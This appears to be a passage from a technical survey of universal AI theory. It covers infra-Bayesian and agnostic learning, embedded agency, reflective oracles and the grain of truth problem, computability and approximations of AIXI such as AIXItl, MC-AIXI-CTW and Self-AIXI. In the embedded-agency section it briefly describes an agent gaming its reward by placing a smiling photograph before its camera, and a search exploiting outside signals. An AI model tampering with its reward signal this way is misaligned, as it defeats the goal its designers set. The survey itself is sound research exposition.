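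*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for linear bandits in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. Its regret bound over $m$ rounds was originally of order $m^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{m}$. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The original algorithm plays each action for a fixed number of rounds, while the improved one stops playing an action as soon as the average outcome strays too far from what the agent expected. No algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors.

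This result depends on the shapes of the outcome and action sets. Finding the best action becomes NP-hard, even when the agent knows the true hypothesis, if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of all probability distributions over a finite set) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat sides). Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is computationally hard. So although incomplete hypotheses let an agent avoid modeling the whole world, the remaining computation can still be hard.

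### Is the worst case the right target?

The most obvious objection is that worst-case agents are too cautious. Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward this caution loses in a bandit with two arms, which gave rewards 70% and 30% of the time. In some worlds, called risky, the better arm also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the safe and risky worlds and planned for the worse of the two.

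| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a bad prior causes, but in safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian agent with a good prior. Both agents had the safe and the risky worlds among their hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the true environment is missing from them.

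Defenders can reply that this agent was cautious because its designers treated "safe or risky" as something that nature decides, so no amount of data could settle it. If "safe" and "risky" had been separate hypotheses, an optimistic learner like Kosoy's would have tried the better arm and competed with the higher guarantee, though it would have risked the loss of 1,000. The designer therefore still has to decide what the agent should learn and what it should guard against.

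A hypothesis can be true but useless. The set of all environments always contains the real one, but its guarantee is zero for every policy, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. A useful class needs hypotheses broad enough to be true but narrow enough to guide action. Appel and Kosoy accept this when they describe the realizability assumption as "much weaker and more realistic" rather than unnecessary. An agent can also meet the weaker benchmark while missing reward it could have earned. If an elevator alternates between working and failing, an agent whose only true hypothesis is "anything can happen" will take the stairs and have no regret, although it could earn 0.75 a day by riding on alternate days.

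### Competing with the nearest hypothesis

Agnostic learning keeps complete hypotheses and accepts that all of them may be wrong. A typical guarantee has the form

$$R_m \le o(m) + m\cdot\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} d(\nu,\mu),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between environments and $o(m)$ is a term that grows more slowly than $m$. If the nearest hypothesis is at a distance of 0.02, the agent may lose up to 20 for every 1,000 steps, forever. Another form of agnostic guarantee compares the agent with the best policy in a given set. This would help the robot that the busy lobby misled. By trying both the stairs and the elevator and comparing their actual rewards, it would find that the stairs are better.

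Comparing rewards takes a lot of data when there are many policies. Kosoy and Pathak point out that regret in bandits grows with the square root of the number of policies. With a million policies and a million rounds, a bound of order $\sqrt{10^6 \times 10^6}$ equals the most the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing. They also report that agnostic reinforcement learning usually takes an infeasible amount of data except for very simple problems.

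Distance is also a poor measure for hypotheses that are right only in some situations. Appel and Kosoy note that agnostic bounds typically require a good approximation in every state, whereas realistic models often fail outside particular regions. A model that is perfect on weekdays and completely wrong on weekends is far from the truth by this standard. An incomplete hypothesis can describe weekdays and leave weekends unspecified.

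The two approaches are compatible. One can turn an ordinary hypothesis $\nu$ into an infra-Bayesian one by letting nature choose any environment and adding that environment's distance from $\nu$ to the agent's reward. Learning a class of these hypotheses is then equivalent to learning the original class agnostically.

A universal prior can help even when none of its hypotheses matches the whole environment. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict the computable part of a sequence even if the rest is uncomputable, as long as the computable part is deterministic. For example, it would learn that the elevator runs every weekday even if no program could generate the weekend results. The theorem covers only prediction, so it doesn't determine how an agent should act on the weekend.

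### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI already uses some incomplete hypotheses, because its mixture includes programs that stop predicting at some point. For a hypothesis $\nu$ and a history $x$, the missing probability is

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a}\nu(xa),$$

where $xa$ is the history followed by one more symbol. Theorists have often interpreted this as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument for that reading and suggest that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance. The hypothesis then stands for a convex set of distributions, one for every way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures.

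They calculate expected rewards with the Choquet integral, which generalizes the ordinary average and here gives the worst-case expected reward over this set. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, this equals AIXI's usual value, because the worst future after a hypothesis stops is a reward of zero forever. The agent then makes the same decisions whether it treats the stop as death or as ignorance about a future for which it assumes the worst.

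The two readings can give different results if the lowest possible reward is above zero. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the ending means death. If the ending means ignorance, the worst future still earns 1 per step, because no lower reward is possible. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose it.

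Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of goals, which forces a choice between reading the missing probability as ignorance and reading it as death. A technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that a program can approximate the resulting value from below for suitable nonnegative goals, which can be impossible under the death reading if some rewards are negative. But they say that the ignorance reading doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that redistributing the missing probability in a principled way might be better.

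This approach covers only one kind of incompleteness, where a hypothesis stops making predictions and never resumes. A program that stops on the first Saturday makes no predictions about the following Monday, so it can't represent an environment that is predictable on weekdays but unknown on weekends. For that, the agent needs hypotheses that can skip the parts they don't cover and then start predicting again.

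## Agents that are part of the environment they model

The agents described so far are separate from their environments. They send actions and receive percepts, but nothing in the environment can change how they choose. The delivery robot, however, runs on a computer inside the building. It can fall down the elevator shaft or lose power, and a technician can reprogram it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "embedded" and contrast them with agents in traditional models, which never have to reason about their own parts.

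The standard setting also assumes that the agent's class of environments includes the true one. A world that contains another AIXI is not computable, so it is not in AIXI's class, and AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict the other AIXI.

### When the world can reach the agent

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. In AIXI's formula, the same maximization chooses every future action, and no environment can replace it. AIXI can represent a change to its program indirectly, as an environment that ignores its actions from some point on. But direct evidence for this hypothesis would arrive only after the change, when AIXI is no longer running.

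In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares (2015) gives an example that the standard setting can't express. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one, or it can crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very long computation. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. The reward therefore depends on how the agent computes its action, but an environment in the standard setting receives only the action. A program that looks up the box's code might get all ten prizes, while one that searches for it gets none.

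Soares asks for a theory of "naturalized induction," in which an agent learns about the universe that computes it. Solomonoff's theory specifies which environments to consider, how to weight them and how to score predictions. None of these is clear for an embedded agent. Most programs that could serve as environments don't contain the agent, so it makes little sense to test the agent against all of them, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain an agent. It is also unclear whether an agent should score better for building a new sensor, or for making its surroundings easier to predict.

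A predictor can also be too large to fit within any of its own hypotheses. Suppose it considers every program of up to 20 bits and runs each for up to 1,000 steps before each prediction. There are about two million such programs, so the predictor may need about two billion steps per prediction. A universe that contains the predictor must also run for at least that many steps, so it is not among the predictor's hypotheses. As Soares puts it, such a predictor gives zero probability to its own existence.

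Being part of the environment also complicates planning. AIXI evaluates an action by feeding it to each environment program and reading the result. If the program contains the robot, and both are deterministic, the program already determines that the robot will, for example, take the stairs tomorrow. There is no separate input to change, so it is unclear what "if the robot took the elevator" means. For reasons like these, MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that embedded agents face several problems different from AIXI's, so an approximate solution to AIXI's problem is not enough.

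The reward signal also passes through the world. An agent rewarded when its camera shows smiles can put a photograph of a smiling face in front of the lens. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillating circuit. The search instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The experimenters had treated the circuit as separate from its surroundings, but the search could use signals from outside it.

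### Adding the agent's actions to its predictions

The most direct fix is for the agent to predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter analyze "joint AIXI," which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. However, the agent's actions come from maximizing over the mixture, and none of the mixture's hypotheses describes this process. Wyeth and Hutter therefore make the worst-case assumption that the actions may form any sequence.

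Joint AIXI can fail to predict rewards even in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward is 1 if the agent plays 1 and 0 if it plays 0. A proof using earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane shows that, for some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture gives to the correct reward does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero.

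A standard correction fixes this by scaling up the probabilities of the possible next digits at each step so that they add up to 1. The corrected predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does. The original mixture failed because it kept giving weight to programs that stop, and therefore to the possibility that no further reward would arrive. It can't have been predicting the wrong reward, because rescaling wouldn't have fixed that.

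Nobody knows whether the correction also works in stochastic environments. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the harmful sequences, so the result shows only that the usual guarantee is missing.

### Two agents that try to simulate each other

Suppose an inspection robot starts work in the delivery robot's building. Each morning, both robots choose between two working elevators at the same time. The inspector earns 1 if they choose the same one, and the delivery robot earns 1 if they don't. Game theorists call this matching pennies.

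If each robot knows the other's program, the delivery robot can run the inspector's program to predict which elevator the inspector will choose. But that program runs the delivery robot's program, which runs the inspector's again, and so on without end, so neither robot ever reaches a decision. Even if one robot has enough extra computing power to finish simulating the other, the weaker robot still has no complete model of the stronger one.

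A Bayesian agent can start with a prior over another agent's possible policies and learn from experience. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that when players in a repeated game learn this way, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy. The result requires each player to act optimally given its beliefs and to assign positive prior probability to the policies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer called the second condition a "grain of truth."

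The difficulty is finding a class of policies that includes the best policies for agents who assume that other agents' policies come from that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains policies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also in the class. But if tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the best response may no longer be in the class.

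Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a larger class changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may again be missing from the class. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the optimal agents defined over it.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

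In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer by itself. Turing machines with an ordinary oracle can't solve the grain of truth problem, because the oracle can't answer some questions about agents that use it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle.

Each question asks whether a program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than a fraction $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. For programs that never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs in a consistent way.

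Letting the oracle randomize its answers avoids a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be false. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would be false too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case either answer is allowed. If the threshold in the query were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

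The same mechanism settles the elevator game. If the delivery robot favored the left elevator, the inspector would always go left, and the delivery robot would then do better on the right. The only consistent solution is for both robots to choose each elevator with probability one half.

Programs with access to a reflective oracle define a new class of environments, which contains every computable one. Leike and colleagues show that it also contains Bayes-optimal agents for the class, in two steps:

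1. The mixture of all environments in the class is itself in the class. A program can find its probabilities to any precision by asking the oracle about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on.
2. To choose between two actions, an agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(V_1 - V_2 + 1)$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of the actions. It then asks whether this probability exceeds one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, but then either action is optimal.

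In Leike's words, each agent then has a grain of truth even if the environment contains "other Bayesian agents of equal power."

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one. It writes down trial answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs those questions mention for $k$ steps, and checks for contradictions. If it finds none, it adds another question and refines the answers; otherwise it goes back and tries others. The answers eventually settle, which makes the oracle limit-computable, though nobody can tell when they have settled. AIXI is not limit-computable, so the version with the oracle is in this sense easier to compute, even though it can model agents as powerful as itself.

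### What the agents converge to

Leike and colleagues' convergence theorem covers agents that initially know neither the rules of the game nor that other agents exist. Let $\sigma_i$ be the environment as agent $i$ experiences it, with all the other agents included. If every agent's policy is computable with the oracle and asymptotically optimal in mean for the class, then for every agent and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

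$$\Pr\left[V^{*}_{\sigma_i}(h^i_{<t}) - V^{\pi_i}_{\sigma_i}(h^i_{<t}) < \varepsilon\right] \to 1 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Each agent's policy is thus almost certain to become a nearly best response to the others. The proof is short because each $\sigma_i$ is an ordinary environment in the class, so the single-agent theory applies to it. Thompson sampling, which follows the best policy for one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, satisfies the conditions.

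Bayes-optimal agents may fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium when they don't know the game. In Leike and colleagues' example, one player of matching pennies repeats "left, left, right" forever and the other always goes left. If the two robots played this way, the inspector would earn an average of 2/3 a day and the delivery robot 1/3. Either could earn 1 a day by changing its policy, but a dogmatic prior can stop both from trying by making them expect permanent punishment for deviating.

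The theorem has the same weaknesses as asymptotic optimality. It gives no rate of convergence, and it still holds if both robots fall down the elevator shaft while exploring.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It proves that in a repeated game with known rules, Bayesian agents with a universal mixture over each other's policies end up playing almost as in a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper claimed this without constructing the necessary class of policies, and wrongly required every agent to know that the others are Bayesian. The new proof also allows more than two actions. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues add the condition that Thompson sampling's prior weights sum to exactly 1, which the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ do not.

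If both robots care mostly about the next day's reward, they choose each elevator about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomize, and the robots do so only because the two elevators have exactly equal values. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that if a small random real number changes each reward, such ties almost never occur and the players don't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued rewards. The oracle can also make the values equal by adjusting the robots' beliefs through the probability it assigns on behalf of programs that never halt.

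### Who gives everyone the same oracle?

Vanessa Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution requires every agent to use the same one. Someone must therefore have coordinated the agents' designs in advance.

Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle may lead both robots to keep left, while another may lead both to keep right, and both oracles are consistent. If one robot uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they collide. The theorems don't guarantee that the robots will learn from the collision, because a robot with a different oracle may be outside the class.

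The objection applies only to other agents of the same idealized kind, but those are the agents the oracle was meant to handle. An agent can still learn to predict an ordinary program, such as a robot that always keeps right, because Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains every computable environment whichever oracle defines it. They accept that a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

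### Learning which universe contains the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, combines joint prediction with a solution to the grain of truth problem. Its hypotheses are "universes." A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of the agent's next action as well as of its next percept. The agent's mixture over universes, $\rho$, predicts percepts by

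$$\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})}.$$

In the standard setting, only percepts change the weights. The second equation also updates them on the agent's actions, raising the weight of universes that predicted the action it took. The agent's actions therefore become evidence about the rest of the world.

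This affects decisions when agents resemble each other. Suppose two delivery robots share a charger, and each can share it or try to keep it. These are the rewards for the robot that chooses the row:

| | Other robot shares | Other robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.8 | 0 |
| Keep | 1 | 0.3 |

An ordinary agent treats the other robot's choice as independent of its own. Keeping the charger is then better whatever the other robot does, so two such agents both keep it and earn 0.3 each. An embedded agent might instead give a weight of 0.8 to universes in which both robots run the same program and make the same choice, and 0.2 to universes in which their choices are unrelated. In both kinds of universe, it considers sharing and keeping equally likely before it decides. If it shares, the other robot shares with probability 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.72. If it keeps the charger, the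 other robot shares with probability 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.37. With these rewards, sharing is better whenever the weight on identical programs exceeds one third.

Philosophers call this rule evidential decision theory. It recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. The main objection to the evidential rule is that the robot's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Suppose technicians program the robots to take the stairs on days when they expect a power failure. A robot that doesn't know the forecast might then avoid the stairs because taking them would be bad news, even though avoiding them does nothing to keep the power on. Meulemans and colleagues defend using the evidential rule by arguing that it makes new forms of cooperation possible and that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities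 of this kind. The second reason is practical and doesn't show that the rule is rational.

A universal prior favors shorter descriptions, so it makes the agent expect some resemblance between itself and its environment. If a robot's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two robots with separate programs takes 2,000 bits, but describing two copies might take only 1,020, with 20 bits for the instruction to run the program twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, whereas it carries none under a prior that treats the two as independent.

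They also prove that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agents' predictions converge to the truth and their behavior approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium," in which each policy is nearly the best response given that agent's own beliefs. This doesn't guarantee cooperation. A robot that always keeps the charger learns to predict what happens when it does, but may stay wrong forever about what would happen if it shared. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the agents' actual similarities requires further conditions.

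Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes so that the true universe is among the hypotheses. They also construct an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which is a predictor for universes whose inhabitants may use the same predictor. They prove that it exists, but no program can compute it, because a short program could run any computable predictor and always print the digit to which that predictor assigns the lower probability. Programs can, however, approximate a suitable reflective oracle in the limit.

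The framework only partly restores the link between the agent and its own hardware. A universe can contain a magnet that scrambles the robot's memory and makes its later actions erratic. But when the agent calculates its best response, it replaces the universe's predictions of its actions with the policy it is evaluating, so it plans as if it will still choose well after passing the magnet. An agent that optimized only its next action, and used the mixture to predict its later actions, could take the damage into account.

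The theory also still leaves out the resources that computation uses. Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but they see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because it leaves open how the agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already compute everything it needs gains nothing from a faster processor, so we can't use the theory to work out how much reward a real robot should give up for one.

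## Approximating the ideal agent

No program can compute AIXI's actions, so a real robot can only approximate them. Some uncomputable functions are easier to approximate than others, so a designer first needs to know how hard AIXI is to approximate.

### Computing AIXI in the limit

A function is limit-computable if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell which revision is the last. Suppose the delivery robot wants to know whether a program will ever stop. It can start by answering "no," run the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. The robot ends up with the right answer, but it can never be certain that a "no" is final.

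Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, because an ordinary program can't approximate anything harder. They prove that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it, fails this test on some reference machines. There are two difficulties:

- **Ties.** If two elevators have exactly the same value, the program's estimates for them may keep swapping places forever, so the program never settles on a choice.
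- **Programs that stop predicting.** The original definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose a ride pays 1, after which the environment ends, while the stairs pay 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that uses this definition takes the stairs, because it gives a future that ends no value at all. To calculate such values, it has to work out which futures never end.

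An agent can avoid the first difficulty by accepting any policy whose value is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best. It can avoid the second by counting every reward it receives, even if the environment ends later. The table lists what is enough to compute each agent's policy. A halting oracle reports whether any given program will ever stop.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
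|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment | In the limit | An ordinary program |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | In the limit, with a halting oracle | In the limit |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting every reward | In the limit, with a halting oracle | In the limit |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | In the limit, with a stronger oracle | In the limit, with a halting oracle |

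Under the original definition, some reference machines make even an approximately optimal policy impossible to compute in the limit, so accepting a small loss is not enough by itself. Leike also constructs a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp, which sets aside periods for exploration, and proves that it is weakly asymptotically optimal.

These results are of limited use to a robot that has to act by a deadline. It can stop the program at any time and use the current answer, but it cannot tell how far that answer is from the final one.

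### Searching all short, fast programs

One way to get a computable agent is to limit the programs it considers. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes AIXI*tl*, which considers every policy program of at most $l$ bits that needs at most $t$ steps per action.

The agent has to decide which of these programs to follow. It can't calculate their values in the universal mixture, because no program can compute the mixture. Putting a time limit on the programs in the mixture works for prediction, but Hutter reports that it fails for AIXI. AIXI*tl* instead requires each policy program to output a promise along with its action. The promise is a number that must never exceed the program's true value in the universal mixture. The agent then works as follows:

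1. Before its first action, check every string up to a certain length to see whether it is a proof that some program never promises too much.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are at most $l$ bits long.
3. At each time step, run all of them for at most $t$ steps on the history so far.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest promise.

The proofs are necessary because a program could otherwise be selected every time by outputting the maximum reward as its estimate. As the limits on program length, running time and proof length grow, AIXI*tl*'s behavior converges to AIXI's.

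Each action takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. The following times are for $t$ = 1 million and a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second:

| Maximum program length | Steps per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | About 1 second |
| 60 bits | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | About 13 days |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | About 40 billion years |

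A 100-bit program is about as long as 12 characters of text. Searching for proofs adds on the order of $10^{307}$ steps if the proofs can be up to 1,000 bits long.

AIXI*tl*'s promise is always at least as high as that of any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. But a program may choose excellent actions even if little can be proved about it, and AIXI*tl* would then follow a worse program with a better proof. Hutter expects that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality would be very difficult.

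### Penalizing slow programs

AIXI*tl* has a sharp cutoff, so it ignores a program that needs one step too many. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gradual penalty in 2002 with the speed prior. In a simple version of it, a program $p$ that needs $t(p)$ steps to print the log has the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}.$$

Doubling the running time therefore reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Suppose a 20-bit program takes about a billion steps ($2^{30}$) to reproduce the elevator's log, and a 40-bit program takes about a thousand ($2^{10}$). Under Solomonoff's prior, the shorter program has about a million times more weight. Under the speed prior, both have a weight of $2^{-50}$. The penalty also reduces the influence of the manipulators that might live inside simulated universes. If such a universe had to run for $10^{40}$ steps, the penalty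 on its program would be equivalent to about 133 extra bits of length.

Filan, Leike and Hutter proved in 2016 that a predictor with this kind of prior does well whenever an algorithm can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. But no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the predictor itself, and the known method can take doubly exponential time. The penalty also rests on a questionable assumption about the world, because it counts against any hypothesis in which the robot's surroundings do far more computing than the robot can, as the real world probably does.

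### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. The agent predicts with context-tree weighting instead of the class of all programs, and it replaces AIXI's planning method with Monte Carlo tree search.

Context-tree weighting encodes the history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the last few. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how far back to look in each situation. One tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. For each situation the tree distinguishes, it counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

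$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being a 1. Smaller trees get more weight, as simple programs do in AIXI.

Suppose the elevator failed on the first day, then alternated between working and failing for the next six days. If trees can condition on at most the previous day, there are only two, with equal prior weights. The tree that doesn't condition on the previous day gives the six-day log a probability of 0.5%. The tree that does gives it 9.8%, so its weight rises to about 95%. The mixture then gives an 86% probability that the elevator will work the next day.

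The number of trees grows extremely fast with the maximum depth, from five at a maximum depth of two to 677 at four and 458,330 at five. The algorithm still calculates the exact average over all of them, and the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the maximum depth. It can do this because the trees share branches, so one update changes the predictions of many trees at once.

The planner uses the mixture to simulate one future at a time, instead of doing AIXI's full calculation over all possible futures. It adds what it finds to a search tree and averages the rewards that followed each action. It then adds a bonus to each average, larger for actions it has tried less often, and simulates the action with the highest total. For example, an action simulated 90 times with an average of 0.6 might get a bonus of 0.23, while one simulated 10 times with an average of 0.5 might get 0.68,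 so the planner would try the second action next. Beyond the edge of the search tree, it picks actions at random until it reaches its horizon. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values that the full calculation would give.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games and mazes without giving it the rules. In "Tiger," one of two doors hides a tiger, and opening it loses 100 points. The other hides gold worth 10. Listening uses up 1 point and identifies the tiger's door with 85% accuracy. Opening the door reported safe loses 6.5 points on average after one report but gains about 6.7 after two matching reports, so the agent has to learn to give up points for information. In the "extended" version, the agent starts out seated. Listening helps only while it is seated, and it has to stand up before it can open a door. The table lists what the agent needed to perform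 close to the optimum in six of the tasks.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid where every square looks the same | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a player with a bias | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
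| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In the grid, a full search over the agent's 12-step horizon would have to consider about 69 billion futures, whereas the agent used 500 simulations. The search tree helped most in Extended Tiger, where the agent averaged 3.97 points per step. A simpler planner that only compared first actions and then simulated random play averaged −0.97. In most of the other tasks, the simpler planner did about as well as the agent.

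Veness and colleagues also compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, by plotting average reward against experience. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task in the comparison. Active-LZ improved steadily but much more slowly, and U-Tree became too slow to run for long periods.

The agent's memory was short. In the grid, a step takes up 4 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers 24 steps. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings in a 17 × 17 maze. A step in this game takes up 26 bits, so the same context covers fewer than four steps, far too few to remember the layout of the maze. A deeper tree would cover more steps, but it would need more data because it has to learn separate counts for each situation it distinguishes.

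The agent also needed help with exploration. In principle it tries an unfamiliar action when the information is worth the reward it gives up, as AIXI does, but it only counts benefits that arrive within its short planning horizon. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take many random actions while it learned, and turned these off to measure its performance. The theoretical guarantees apply to environments in which the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent steps. The argument that the agent comes to act well also assumes it can recover from mistakes.

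### Compressing histories into states

A context tree predicts every bit of every percept, including those that don't affect the reward. Feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter proposed in 2009, instead looks for a small set of states that captures what is relevant to the reward. A feature map assigns each history to a state, such as "it is Saturday." The agent scores each map by the number of bits it takes to encode the sequence of states, given the actions, plus the number it takes to encode the sequence of rewards, given the states and actions. It prefers the map with the shortest total code, treats the resulting states as an MDP, and uses ordinary methods to plan or learn in it.

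Take the elevator that runs every weekday and never on weekends, and suppose the robot has ridden it every day for 52 weeks. These are the code lengths for three maps, without the small cost of describing the probabilities themselves:

| What the state records | Code length |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 314 bits |
| Whether the elevator worked the day before | 292 bits |
| The day of the week | 0 bits |

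The third map scores best by a wide margin, and the resulting MDP has only seven states. Adding whether the lobby is busy would lengthen the code for the states without shortening the code for the rewards. The method would therefore leave this out, although the lobby misled the Bayesian robot in an earlier example.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, identify a gap in the theory behind this method. Hutter proved in 2014 that every environment has a map to an MDP whose best policy is also nearly optimal in the original environment, but he didn't show how an agent could find the map. Other results cover learning the map but not using it to choose actions.

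### Self-AIXI

All the planners so far search through possible future actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead. It has one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and another over policies, $\zeta$, which it updates by watching what it does. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward on the assumption that it will afterward behave as $\zeta$ predicts:

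$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\zeta$ from then on.

Suppose the robot can spend a day fetching a key, which earns nothing but lets it use an express elevator that earns 1 the next day. Taking the stairs earns 0.4 on either day. Over two days, fetching the key earns 0 + 1 = 1.0 and taking the stairs earns 0.8, so AIXI would fetch the key. A Self-AIXI robot might at first expect that, once it has the key, it will use the express elevator with probability 0.3 and otherwise take the stairs. It then values fetching the key at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is less than 0.8, so it takes the stairs.

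If the robot ever gets the key, it will use the express elevator, because 1 is more than 0.4. Each time this happens, its prediction of its own behavior improves. Once it expects to use the express elevator more than two thirds of the time, it starts fetching the key on purpose. In this way the robot gradually learns to carry out a plan without ever searching for one.

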